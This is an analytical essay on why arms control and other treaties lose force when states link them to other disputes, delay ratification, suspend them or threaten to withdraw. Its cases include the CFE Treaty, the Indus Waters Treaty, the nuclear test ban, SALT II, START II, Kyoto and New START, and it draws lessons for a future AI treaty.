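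By this stage each state has escaped the obligations it disliked most. Formally ending the treaty would gain it little more and would let the other state blame it for the collapse. Governments seem to care about this blame. In June 2023, at the conference that discussed Russia's withdrawal, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said that if the treaty ever ceased to be in force, "the entire blame" would fall on the United States and its allies. A government may also keep a treaty because it wants the option of resuming it. An AI treaty could lose its substance in the same way if a government held up an update because of a separate dispute, such as one over chip export controls.

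It is less certain that linkage caused the CFE Treaty's collapse. Graef puts more weight on the failure of Russia and the West to agree on Russia's place in Europe, which would make the argument over the troops a symptom. Some evidence supports him. Ratification was only one of Russia's six demands in 2007, and by 2011 Russia was rejecting the rule on host-country consent even though it had ratified a treaty that contained it. NATO and Russia therefore disagreed about a principle of the adapted treaty itself, so the troops were not entirely a separate matter.

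Ratification by NATO members might therefore not have kept Russia in the treaty for good. But in the years between Russia's ratification and its suspension, they could have brought an updated treaty into force with Russia as a party. That treaty could have covered the new NATO members and removed one of Russia's stronger complaints. Linkage probably made the treaty fail earlier, and it gave Russia a reason for suspension that it could defend in public.

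### Why governments link disputes anyway

Linkage can also make agreements possible by giving governments more to trade. Suppose a missile treaty would bring one state a benefit of 5 and the other a loss of 2, while a fishing agreement would bring the first state a loss of 1 and the second a benefit of 4. Each state would reject the agreement that leaves it worse off, so neither agreement would succeed alone. If the states combine them, the first gains 4 and the second gains 2, so both have a reason to sign.

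The Istanbul summit may have worked partly this way. NATO governments could present the adapted treaty together with a Russian promise to leave Georgia and Moldova, and Russia could expect a treaty that suited it better. The Indus Waters Treaty, which divides six rivers between India and Pakistan, also combined different kinds of benefit. India paid $174 million towards the works needed to carry it out, according to The Tribune's *Indias national interests at heart of Indus Treaty debate, says analyst*.

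Tying the same issues together is riskier once an agreement is working. States that fail to negotiate a package are no worse off than before, but if they fall out over fishing after signing, they may lose a missile limit that still benefits them both. A tie that both sides accepted at the start can help to discourage cheating, because each would lose something by cheating on either part. When one side adds a tie later, it demands further concessions for an agreement whose terms the other side thought were settled.

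Linkage also works better when the demand is clear. *The river in between* (Khan, 2026) describes how Türkiye threatened in the 1990s to cut the flow of the Euphrates unless Syria stopped sheltering the Kurdistan Workers' Party and its leader, Abdullah Öcalan. Syria held out for several years, then expelled Öcalan in 1998 and signed an agreement with Türkiye. Cooperation over water eventually resumed. The demand was clear because everyone could see whether Öcalan had left. But Syria gave way only after Türkiye had massed troops on the border, so the case is better evidence about military threats than about water.

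### The Indus Waters Treaty

India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty in September 1960, with the World Bank as mediator. India received the three eastern rivers, the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej. The three western rivers, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, went mainly to Pakistan, which depends on them for most of its farming. India may use the western rivers only in limited ways, such as for hydroelectric plants that store little water. The treaty provided for a joint commission, regular exchanges of river data, a neutral expert to decide technical questions and a court of arbitration for other disputes. The treaty stayed in force through three wars between the two countries.

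The two governments had been arguing about the treaty itself for years. Pakistan brought a case in 2016 over two Indian plants, Kishanganga on a tributary of the Jhelum and Ratle on the Chenab, because it believed their designs broke the treaty's limits. India had been asking Pakistan for about two years to discuss changes to the treaty, citing population growth, energy needs and climate change, according to SCC Online's *Indus Waters Treaty*.

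On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India placed the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. India did not call this a withdrawal, and the treaty does not allow either state to withdraw alone. Under Article XII(4), it stays in force until the two governments conclude another treaty to end it.

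A five-member Court of Arbitration in The Hague has issued several rulings since then, but India refuses to take part. The World Bank started both a neutral expert process and the court in 2022, and India argues that the court is illegal because the two cannot deal with the same questions at once. The court had already unanimously rejected India's objections to its jurisdiction in July 2023. On 27 June 2025 it ruled that the abeyance did not limit its power to hear the case, and in August it held that India must let the western rivers flow for Pakistan's unrestricted use, apart from the exceptions in the treaty.

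The court addressed the treaty's status on 31 August 2026, and ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) describes its reasoning. India had claimed a sovereign right to act, but the court replied that sovereignty does not free a state from its treaties. It found that Pakistan had not breached the treaty by objecting to Indian plants, since the treaty expressly allowed such objections. Pakistan had not breached it by declining to negotiate changes either, because the treaty did not require it to, and the court found evidence that Pakistan had been willing to talk.

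The court held that India's allegation about terrorism, even if true, would not amount to a material breach of a treaty that deals only with the use of the rivers. It also saw no evidence that terrorism had stopped India from building its plants. It rejected India's arguments from changed circumstances, and added that a treaty of this kind would continue to operate even during an armed conflict. It found that the abeyance was not a lawful countermeasure, partly because it shut down the treaty's system for settling disputes and made it harder to resume performance. The court concluded unanimously that the treaty remained fully in force.

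Critics of the court's approach think it separates the treaty too neatly from relations between the two countries. Uttam Kumar Sinha, an Indian defence analyst whom Khan interviewed, argues that the whole idea of the treaty was peaceful coexistence and that Pakistan has destroyed that basis. India has a serious grievance if its allegation is true, but the approach seems right for a treaty between two states that have nearly always had some grave dispute. If such disputes could suspend the treaty, it would fail whenever relations were bad, which is when Pakistan most needs a guaranteed supply of water.

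The court also ordered India not to pour concrete for certain parts of the Ratle plant until ninety days after the neutral expert rules on its design, probably in July 2027. ThePrint reports that awards bind only when both parties accept the tribunal, but *The Indus Waters Treaty Arbitration between India and Pakistan* (Pratap, 2026) notes that the court has held that its awards are binding. India rejected the ruling on the day it came out and said the abeyance remained in effect. Pakistan has raised the matter at the United Nations, but by October 2026 the General Assembly had passed no resolution on it.

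### What has changed on the rivers

The first things to stop were the joint commission's meetings and the routine exchange of river data, which India halted within weeks of declaring the abeyance. Pakistani officials have since reported unusual changes in the rivers' flow, according to Arab News' *Pakistan won’t allow water to be used as ‘instrument of geopolitical pressure’* (2026). Without the data, Pakistan has less warning of floods and finds it harder to show whether India or the weather caused these changes.

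India has also continued to build hydropower plants. Khan reports that capacity in Jammu and Kashmir would rise from 3,540 megawatts to more than 5,164 by December 2026, as two plants on the Chenab neared completion. The treaty allows some hydropower on the western rivers, so this does not by itself show that India has broken it.

The division of the water has changed much less. Seventeen months after the abeyance began, India could use little more of the western rivers than before because it lacked reservoirs (Hindustan Times, *17 months after abeyance*, 2026). *India-Pakistan Water Row* (Vatsa, 2026) likewise put large-scale storage or diversion years away. Pakistan therefore still receives most of its water, but this is weak evidence that the treaty constrains India, because India cannot yet keep much more. If India builds reservoirs, how much water it then lets through will be a better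 test.

In the Indus case, as with the CFE Treaty, one side wanted an update and did not get it, the text became outdated, and that side stopped carrying out the treaty while it stayed in force. But Pakistan has not responded by complying selectively. It is downstream and has no water to withhold from India, so it gains more by insisting that the whole treaty still applies. India also linked the treaty to another dispute more directly than NATO did. NATO tied an update to the dispute over Russian troops and kept carrying out the old treaty, whereas India tied its compliance to the dispute over terrorism.

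India's condition may be harder to satisfy than NATO's was. Inspectors can count the troops that leave a base, but it is much harder to prove that a government has "irrevocably" stopped supporting armed groups, particularly when it denies ever having supported them. India's condition includes no date or test, so the abeyance could last indefinitely unless India decides that Pakistan has done enough.

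By late 2026 neither government had changed its position much. In November a Pakistani minister, Musadik Malik, attended a regional forum in Delhi, the first time India had invited a Pakistani minister since the two countries fought in May 2025. On the day he arrived, India's foreign ministry said its position on the treaty had not changed at all, according to Amar Ujala's *एससीओ सभ्यता संवाद* (2026). Two days later Malik said he was ready to discuss the treaty if India formally invited him to talks, Nhân Dân's *Pakistan đề nghị Ấn Độ thảo luận* reported.

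## What happens when key states do not ratify?

NATO's refusal to ratify the adapted CFE Treaty left its members and Russia with the outdated original. Other refusals and delays have had different results. Most states have observed the 1996 nuclear test ban although it has never entered into force. The United States and the Soviet Union also observed SALT II for years, though the US Senate never approved that treaty on nuclear missiles and bombers. START II, a later treaty on the same weapons, failed because Russia attached conditions to its ratification that the United States did not meet. An amendment extending the Kyoto Protocol on climate change got enough ratifications, but it took effect only on the last day of the period it covered.

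### The test ban's missing states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (text in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The ban covers explosions of any size. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes a "zero-yield" standard, which rules out any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. Subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of such a reaction, remain lawful.

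The UN General Assembly endorsed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, and 71 states signed it on the day it opened for signature two weeks later. It enters into force 180 days after all 44 states named in its Annex 2 have ratified it. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* (2026) describes these as states that had nuclear weapons or the potential to build them. The ban therefore cannot take effect without the states most able to test, but any one of the 44 can block it by not ratifying.

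By November 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, but those 179 included only 35 of the 44. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023.

In October 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which needed 67 votes in favour (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). President Obama said in 2009 that he would pursue approval "immediately and aggressively", but he never did. Russia said it revoked its ratification to match the American position. It did not renounce its signature, and in September 2026 its foreign ministry said Russia still had rights and obligations under the treaty, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz (2026).

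### What works without entry into force

The treaty's monitoring network is almost complete. A commission of the signatory states has been building it since 1997. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a plan for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025 the commission had certified 293 of the stations as operational. The stations detect shock waves in the ground, the sea and the air, and collect radioactive particles and gases.

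States that have not ratified help run the network. The only new station certified in 2025 was in China. Russia finished the last of its 32 facilities in December 2023, a month after revoking its ratification. The commission's head, Robert Floyd, told Kommersant in November 2026 that Russia was still operating them and sending their data to Vienna.

But no state has a legal duty to send data until the treaty is in force, as Kommersant pointed out in September 2026. The commission's members also froze its budget in nominal terms for 2026 and 2027, and The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that funding problems threatened the monitoring.

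The largest gap is in on-site inspections, which cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, practised an inspection in Namibia using evidence they had planted.

Inspections matter most for very small explosions, which the network may miss or fail to identify. The United States alleges that China tested a nuclear device at Lop Nor on 22 June 2020 and muffled the shock by setting it off in a large underground chamber, according to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna. China denies testing. American officials say that one of the network's stations picked up the signal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. If the treaty were in force, another party could ask for an inspection. Floyd has said that the mechanisms for settling disputed claims can be used only after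 the treaty enters into force, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026).

The nuclear powers could fill part of this gap without ratifying anything. In 2023 Jill Hruby, who then ran the US nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let each other use radiation detectors to observe their subcritical experiments. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, describes her proposal in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). He wants the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to adopt voluntary measures of this kind, but that would require trust they do not have at present.

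### Does the unratified ban restrain anyone?

States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen afterwards. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed the treaty, conducted the later tests. No signatory has openly tested since it signed.

The treaty is not the only reason for the halt in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union declared a moratorium in 1990 and the United States stopped testing in 1992, four years before the treaty opened for signature. The directors of the US weapons laboratories have also concluded that the American arsenal does not need explosive tests to stay reliable, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*. The ban may therefore have required fairly little of these two states that they would not have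 done anyway.

Events since 2025 have put more strain on the nuclear test ban. In late October 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, replied that his country would test only if the United States did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The Russian government also ordered officials to prepare its Arctic test site in case it was needed.

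Neither state is known to have followed its threat with a test. Kimball said in September 2026 that the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, though he believed it was still exploring its options. An underground blast in Nevada on 30 September used only chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026). In November the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov called it "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*.

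The two governments therefore seem to refrain from testing mainly because each expects the other to respond if it tests. The treaty supports this restraint by making a test easier to detect and more embarrassing to defend. But a government that decided to test would not have to give notice of withdrawal first, as it would if the treaty were in force.

### What does a signature require?

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed but not ratified the test ban must respect its object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it will not join. A state that has ratified has the same duty before the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force is not "unduly delayed".

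Under this proviso, a state that has ratified the test ban could plausibly argue that, after thirty years, the delay is undue and its ratification no longer imposes the duty. Its signature might still impose it, because the rule for signatories has no time limit.

A nuclear explosion would almost certainly defeat the purpose of a treaty that bans all nuclear explosions. The Arms Control Association holds that Russia, as a signatory, must not defeat that purpose even after revoking its ratification. Whether the United States has the same duty is less clear. It has signed but never ratified the Vienna Convention, though lawyers widely treat Article 18 as customary law. The first Trump administration also said it would not seek ratification of the test ban, which one could read as a clear intention not to join. Such an intention would end the duty. However, the United States has not renounced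 its signature of the test ban, whereas Trump announced in April 2019 that he was withdrawing the American signature from the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons sales.

In November 2026 the Iranian diplomat Reza Najafi said that Trump's remarks in favour of nuclear testing had violated the American duty not to defeat the test ban's purpose, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites*. This seems to stretch the duty too far, because a threat to test may weaken confidence in the ban but does not defeat its purpose if no test follows. Najafi also objected to subcritical experiments, which the zero-yield standard allows.

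Article 18 gives less protection to a treaty that sets numerical limits than to a test ban. A state cannot undo a test explosion, but it can retire an excess bomber before a treaty limiting bombers enters into force. Observance of such a treaty depends more on what governments choose to promise each other, as it did with SALT II.

### Seven years of SALT II

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, it limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and to 2,250 from January 1981. It was due to last until the end of 1985.

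The Senate never approved the SALT II treaty. Ronald Reagan called it "fatally flawed" when he ran for president in 1980, but in 1982 he decided that the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He later said he had wanted to create a good atmosphere for talks on deeper cuts (Reagan Library, 1986). The Soviet Union also agreed to abide by the treaty, so both countries had made a political commitment to keep to its terms.

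The limits did change US behaviour. SALT II also set a lower ceiling of 1,320 for certain missile launchers and for bombers with cruise missiles. As the air force fitted more B-52 bombers with cruise missiles, the navy dismantled Poseidon submarines and their missile tubes to stay under the ceiling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*. The submarines were ageing, which made the sacrifice smaller, but the government still scrapped weapons to comply with a treaty that did not formally bind it.

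Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violations in 1984 and 1985 but kept to the SALT II limits. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires* reported his spokesman's announcement that this policy would continue after the treaty's planned expiry. Reagan abandoned the policy in May 1986. The White House explained, in a statement published by the American Presidency Project, that future decisions on nuclear forces would depend on the Soviet threat rather than on the SALT limits. Later that year, the United States exceeded the ceiling with its 131st B-52 equipped with cruise missiles.

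SALT II shows that a treaty can have substance without ratification, but also that a government can easily end such an arrangement. Reagan needed no notice period, legal ground or Senate vote to end it. He had always made American restraint conditional on Soviet restraint, and he decided for himself whether the Soviets had met that condition.

### How conditions killed START II

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993. It would have cut each side's deployed long-range nuclear warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500 and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. The US Senate approved it in January 1996, but the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, held it up for four more years.

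Some of the Duma's objections concerned the treaty itself. Many deputies wanted a plan to fund Russia's nuclear forces until 2010 before they would vote for the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma*. Others worried about American missile defences or NATO's expansion. In 1997 the two governments signed a protocol that gave Russia more time to make the cuts, partly to win the deputies over. But the Duma then postponed votes after two American air campaigns that had nothing to do with the size of Russia's arsenal, against Iraq in December 1998 and Yugoslavia in March 1999, as the Arms Control Association reported.

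The Duma finally approved the treaty in April 2000, on conditions summarised in the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification*. Article 2 of the Duma's resolution gave Russia the right to leave START II if the United States violated or left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 agreement that restricted defences against long-range missiles. Article 4 called for further decisions if the two sides had not concluded a START III by the end of 2003. Under Article 9, START II would not enter into force until the United States had ratified both the 1997 protocol and that year's agreements on the ABM Treaty.

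The last condition gave the decision to the US Senate, where many members wanted to build the defences that the ABM Treaty prohibited. President Clinton never submitted the ABM agreements to the Senate, so START II could not take effect even though both countries' legislatures had approved a version of the treaty.

President George W. Bush then withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty, effective 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II. In a statement published by the Acronym Institute, it blamed the withdrawal and the American failure to ratify the 1997 agreements. Because START II had never entered into force, the only obligation Russia could give up was its duty under Article 18. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, judged the announcement more symbolic than substantive, because the treaty had little chance of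 taking effect and the two presidents had signed a replacement on 24 May.

The Duma had a reasonable military argument for tying the two treaties together. A defence system that could not stop a thousand missiles might stop a few dozen, so a state has more to fear from such a system after giving up most of its missiles. The link between START II and the bombing of Yugoslavia was much weaker.

But the condition did not save the ABM Treaty. A threat to abandon one treaty works only if the other side values that treaty more than what it would have to give up to keep it, and the Bush administration preferred missile defences to START II. Russia lost little, because it could now keep its multi-warhead land-based missiles. The replacement treaty set lower warhead limits but did not ban those missiles, and it had no verification system of its own.

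### The Kyoto amendment that arrived on the last day

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 entered into force in February 2005 and gave developed countries binding targets for greenhouse gas emissions. The first targets covered 2008 to 2012. In December 2012 the parties adopted the Doha Amendment, which set new targets for 37 countries for 2013 to 2020.

The amendment needed acceptance by three quarters of the Protocol's parties, or 144 states, and would take effect ninety days later, according to the UNFCCC, the UN climate secretariat. Nigeria became the 144th just hours before the deadline for the amendment to enter into force in 2020, according to Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020). The amendment took effect on 31 December 2020, the day its targets ended.

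The notes to the *Doha amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* record that an earlier amendment, agreed in 2006 to give Belarus an emissions target, had not yet entered into force.

Most of the countries whose acceptance the amendment needed, including Nigeria, had no targets. They had little to lose by accepting it, but also little reason to hurry. Opposition from the 37 countries with targets had little to do with the wait. A rule that counts every party equally can therefore delay an amendment until enough states that it hardly affects have accepted it.

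The delay did less damage than one might expect from its length, because the parties had agreed that states could apply the amendment provisionally, and the European Union had already put its 2020 target into its own law. Entry into force had a mostly formal effect. According to the UNFCCC, it allowed the secretariat to issue the tradeable emission permits for 2013 to 2020, so that countries could formally comply with their targets after the fact.

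The larger weakness was that several states had no targets for the second period. The United States had never ratified the Protocol, and Canada had withdrawn from it. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained parties but accepted no new targets. Even if the amendment had taken effect in 2013, it would not have limited these states' emissions.

The Kyoto Protocol is still in force, but it has become an empty agreement in an orderly way. Its main obligations, the emissions targets, ran only to 2020, and the parties never agreed on new ones. They still have general duties, such as maintaining national programmes to limit emissions. Governments moved their efforts to the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which each country sets its own target.

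### Does the design of a treaty explain the delay?

In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues tested whether some kinds of treaty are harder to ratify than others, using a database of 128 arms control agreements at Uppsala University. They measured the *ratification gap*, the number or share of signatories that have not ratified. The Arms Trade Treaty had the largest gap by number, at 33 states. By share, the gap was 28 per cent for the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons and 27 per cent for the Outer Space Treaty. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a gap of 100 per cent, but only because its negotiators had made it a political commitment to avoid a vote in the US Senate.

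The gap had no statistically significant relationship with how many verification mechanisms an agreement had, whether it had procedures for compliance and disputes, or whether it had two parties or more than two. Agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, which might mean that credible checks reassure governments, but the correlation was weak.

The authors conclude that domestic politics probably matters more. They point to the two-thirds vote needed in the US Senate, and to bargaining within the Chinese government between the foreign ministry, the armed forces and other agencies. They also note that a longer wait makes it more likely that a new government will take office and change the country's position. They inferred this explanation from individual cases and other research, not from their data.

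Domestic opposition explains the American record on the test ban well. It explains less about Russia, which revoked its ratification to match the United States, or about the Doha Amendment, which mostly had to wait for governments with no strong view. Floyd has suggested that the United States, China and Russia ratify the test ban together, which would make sense if each is unwilling to go first. Domestic opposition and waiting for another state to act can also reinforce each other, as they did when the Duma made START II depend on the US Senate.

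The null result on design deserves some caution too. The study came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026. A handful of agreements account for most of the gap, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Governments also design treaties with ratification in mind, as they did with the Iran deal, which can hide the effect of design on the outcome.

The measure misses much of what happened to the treaties above. Of the test ban's 188 signatories, 179 have ratified it, which leaves a gap of less than 5 per cent, but the nine that have not ratified include the United States, China and Russia. The gap also excludes India, Pakistan and North Korea because they never signed.

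The study did not test the effect of entry-into-force rules, which made a large difference in these cases. The test ban would have been in force for decades if it had required ratification by any 44 states instead of 44 particular ones, though perhaps without the states that matter most. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five ratifications, so it too could enter into force without the most important states.

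Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that stricter inspections did not reduce membership of arms control treaties, but they warn that this may not hold for AI. Companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with laxer rules. Governments that fear losing their AI companies might therefore be less willing to ratify strict inspections than the arms control record implies.

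## What do suspension and threats to withdraw do to an agreement?

A state can usually withdraw lawfully from a treaty it has ratified, and this right affects how the treaty works even if no state uses it. Governments join more readily if they know they can leave, but each can then threaten to leave unless the others give it something. North Korea and Iran have both threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A government that wants neither to comply nor to leave may announce a suspension, as Russia did with New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

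### The exit clause

*(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos 2016) examined a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. The average agreement had a withdrawal clause but no *escape clause*, which would let a party suspend its obligations temporarily without leaving. A government in temporary difficulty therefore often has to choose between complying, leaving and breaking the agreement. This may help explain why governments claim a right to suspend treaties that do not mention suspension.

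Leaving a treaty is usually simple. The most common withdrawal clause requires only advance notice, and a typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs (Helfer, *Exiting Treaties*, 2005). Arms control treaties require more. The ABM Treaty let either side withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interests", and it had to tell the other side what those events were. The NPT and New START have nearly the same clause, with three months' notice instead of the ABM Treaty's six. The state that wants to leave decides for itself whether the events are extraordinary, and nobody can overrule it.

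Helfer describes a trade-off in exit clauses. Before a treaty takes effect, an easy exit works as insurance, so more states ratify and they may accept deeper commitments. Afterwards, it encourages them to leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Strict exit terms discourage this, but they may prevent states from reaching an agreement or lead them to violate it when compliance becomes more burdensome.

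Leaving an exit clause out of an agreement does not reliably keep states in it. The Soviet Union and several allies left the World Health Organization around 1950, although its constitution had no withdrawal clause. They returned within a few years and accepted the organisation's view that they had only stopped participating temporarily.

A long notice period is a compromise between easy exit and no exit. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) draws on Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) to argue that long notice encourages states to join because it protects them from a partner's sudden departure. The Paris climate agreement barred members from giving notice for its first three years and then required twelve months' notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until 4 November 2020,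 and President Biden brought it back 107 days later. The three-year bar had expired by the time Trump gave notice again in January 2025, so the United States was out a year later.

States leave treaties more often than lawyers used to assume. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. But the withdrawals were concentrated in a few treaties. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 per cent, had lost a member through withdrawal. The share was 14 per cent for treaties from the first five years after the war, which suggests that states use withdrawal partly to clear away outdated agreements. Some foreign ministries review their lists of treaties and withdraw from those that are in force but moribund.

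These figures do not measure the effect of threats. Helfer left out two-party treaties, threats that states never carried out, and withdrawal notices taken back before the notice period ended. He points out that his count therefore understates how much governments use exit as a bargaining tool.

### What a threat does before anyone leaves

A threat to leave a treaty can make the other parties less willing to take steps that would be expensive to reverse. Suppose one of the two states with the 500-missile limit has a missile factory it no longer needs. Keeping the factory idle costs $100 million a year, while scrapping it and later rebuilding it would cost $1 billion. If the government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the other state will leave, the expected cost of having to rebuild is $50 million a year, so scrapping the factory is cheaper. If threats from the other state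 raise that estimate to 15 per cent, the expected cost rises to $150 million a year, and keeping the factory is cheaper.

The other state then sees that its partner could quickly build more missiles, and has a reason to keep its own factory. Both states have started to prepare for the treaty's end, though neither has broken it. A short notice period makes this worse, because three months' warning does little to protect a government that needs two years to rebuild a factory.

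The other parties may instead make concessions. The United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, a 1929 treaty on air travel, to get the rules on airlines' liability changed, and withdrew the notice once they were. In 2018 it announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, but stayed after the members reformed the organisation during the notice period.

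Concessions like these can make an agreement stronger. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, studied withdrawals from international organisations up to 2014. One in six was followed by the death of the organisation. A single withdrawal did not raise the risk of death, but the departure of a larger share of the members did. Organisations tended to survive when the strongest state in their region left, often because the remaining members made reforms, and many of the strong states that left later returned.

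These results probably don't carry over to nuclear treaties between two countries, because a two-party treaty ends when either party leaves, while an organisation with fifty members can continue without one of them. The effect of a concession made to keep a member also depends on what is conceded. A reform can fix a real defect, as a change to outdated postal charges might, but relaxing the central obligation removes the agreement's substance.

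Suspension puts more direct pressure on the other parties, because the suspending state stops meeting some of its obligations and can still threaten to stop meeting the rest.

### New START loses its inspections

The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. They exchanged detailed data twice a year, notified each other when weapons moved or changed status, and allowed up to eighteen inspections a year. A joint commission discussed disputes over compliance.

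The inspections were hard to replace. Countries can count missile silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and check how many warheads it carried.

The limits seem to have constrained both countries. The US Navy disabled four of the twenty-four missile tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines to comply, as Jeffrey Lewis explained in the Arms Control Wonk podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026). In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit.

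Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The following February, the United States and Russia extended the treaty to 5 February 2026, using the only extension it allowed. When the United States tried to restart inspections in August 2022, Russia barred American inspectors from its bases. It said that Western sanctions and travel restrictions, imposed over its invasion of Ukraine, prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States. Russia then called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission planned for that November, and in January 2023 the US State Department reported that Russia was not complying with the treaty.

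President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending New START. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and said any future arrangement should take account of British and French nuclear weapons. Russia also complained that the United States had not properly disabled some of its submarine launch tubes and bombers. This complaint may have had some basis, since Lewis thinks the US Navy could reopen the tubes fairly easily.

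Russia could have lawfully left the treaty with three months' notice. Instead it suspended the treaty, as it had suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007. This ended the inspections while keeping the United States subject to the limits, which Russia promised to observe as well until the treaty expired.

The Biden administration called the suspension "legally invalid" and said Russia was still bound. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and Russia's main complaint was about the war in Ukraine rather than nuclear weapons. The American position seems legally stronger, but the inspectors did not return.

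The United States responded with what it described as lawful and reversible countermeasures. In March 2023 it stopped providing the twice-yearly data. On 1 June it stopped notifying Russia of the status and location of its missiles and launchers, and it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both countries continued to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

American officials became less certain over time about how many warheads Russia had deployed. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, though it saw no sign of a large breach. Russia was similarly uncertain about American forces, although the United States had published totals in May 2023 of 1,419 warheads on 662 deployed missiles and bombers.

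By then New START failed three of the four tests of substance. There were no inspections or data exchanges, and the commission had not met since 2021. But both countries appear to have kept roughly within the limits, which were the treaty's central obligation, so it had lost much of its substance, but not all of it. The fixed end date may have made compliance easier, since each government had to exercise restraint for only three more years and neither could build large new forces in that time.

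### After New START

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump at first called this a good idea but did not accept it, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Reports differ on whether an informal understanding replaced New START. On 7 February Lewis and his co-host Aaron Stein discussed an Axios report that Trump's envoys, Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff, had reached a handshake agreement with Russian officials in Abu Dhabi. Both countries would stay within the old limits for six months and start talks on a new treaty. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, however, wrote that the expiry had left the two governments with no arms control treaty, unspoken understanding or negotiations. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026)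 that Trump turned down Putin's offer.

Most likely, the envoys discussed such an arrangement but their governments never put it into effect. The promised talks did not take place, and in August, when the six months would have ended, Kommersant reported that Washington had declined to hold a dialogue. Even a real informal agreement would have achieved little because, as Lewis pointed out, without verification or agreed definitions each country could decide for itself what counted as a deployed weapon. He expected some American submarines to go to sea with more warheads, which Russia could not count.

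A few older agreements between the two countries remain in force, including one from 1971 on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. They help prevent misunderstandings but do not limit either arsenal.

The Trump administration wants China to be part of any new treaty. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. China has long insisted that the two larger powers make deep cuts before it accepts any limits.

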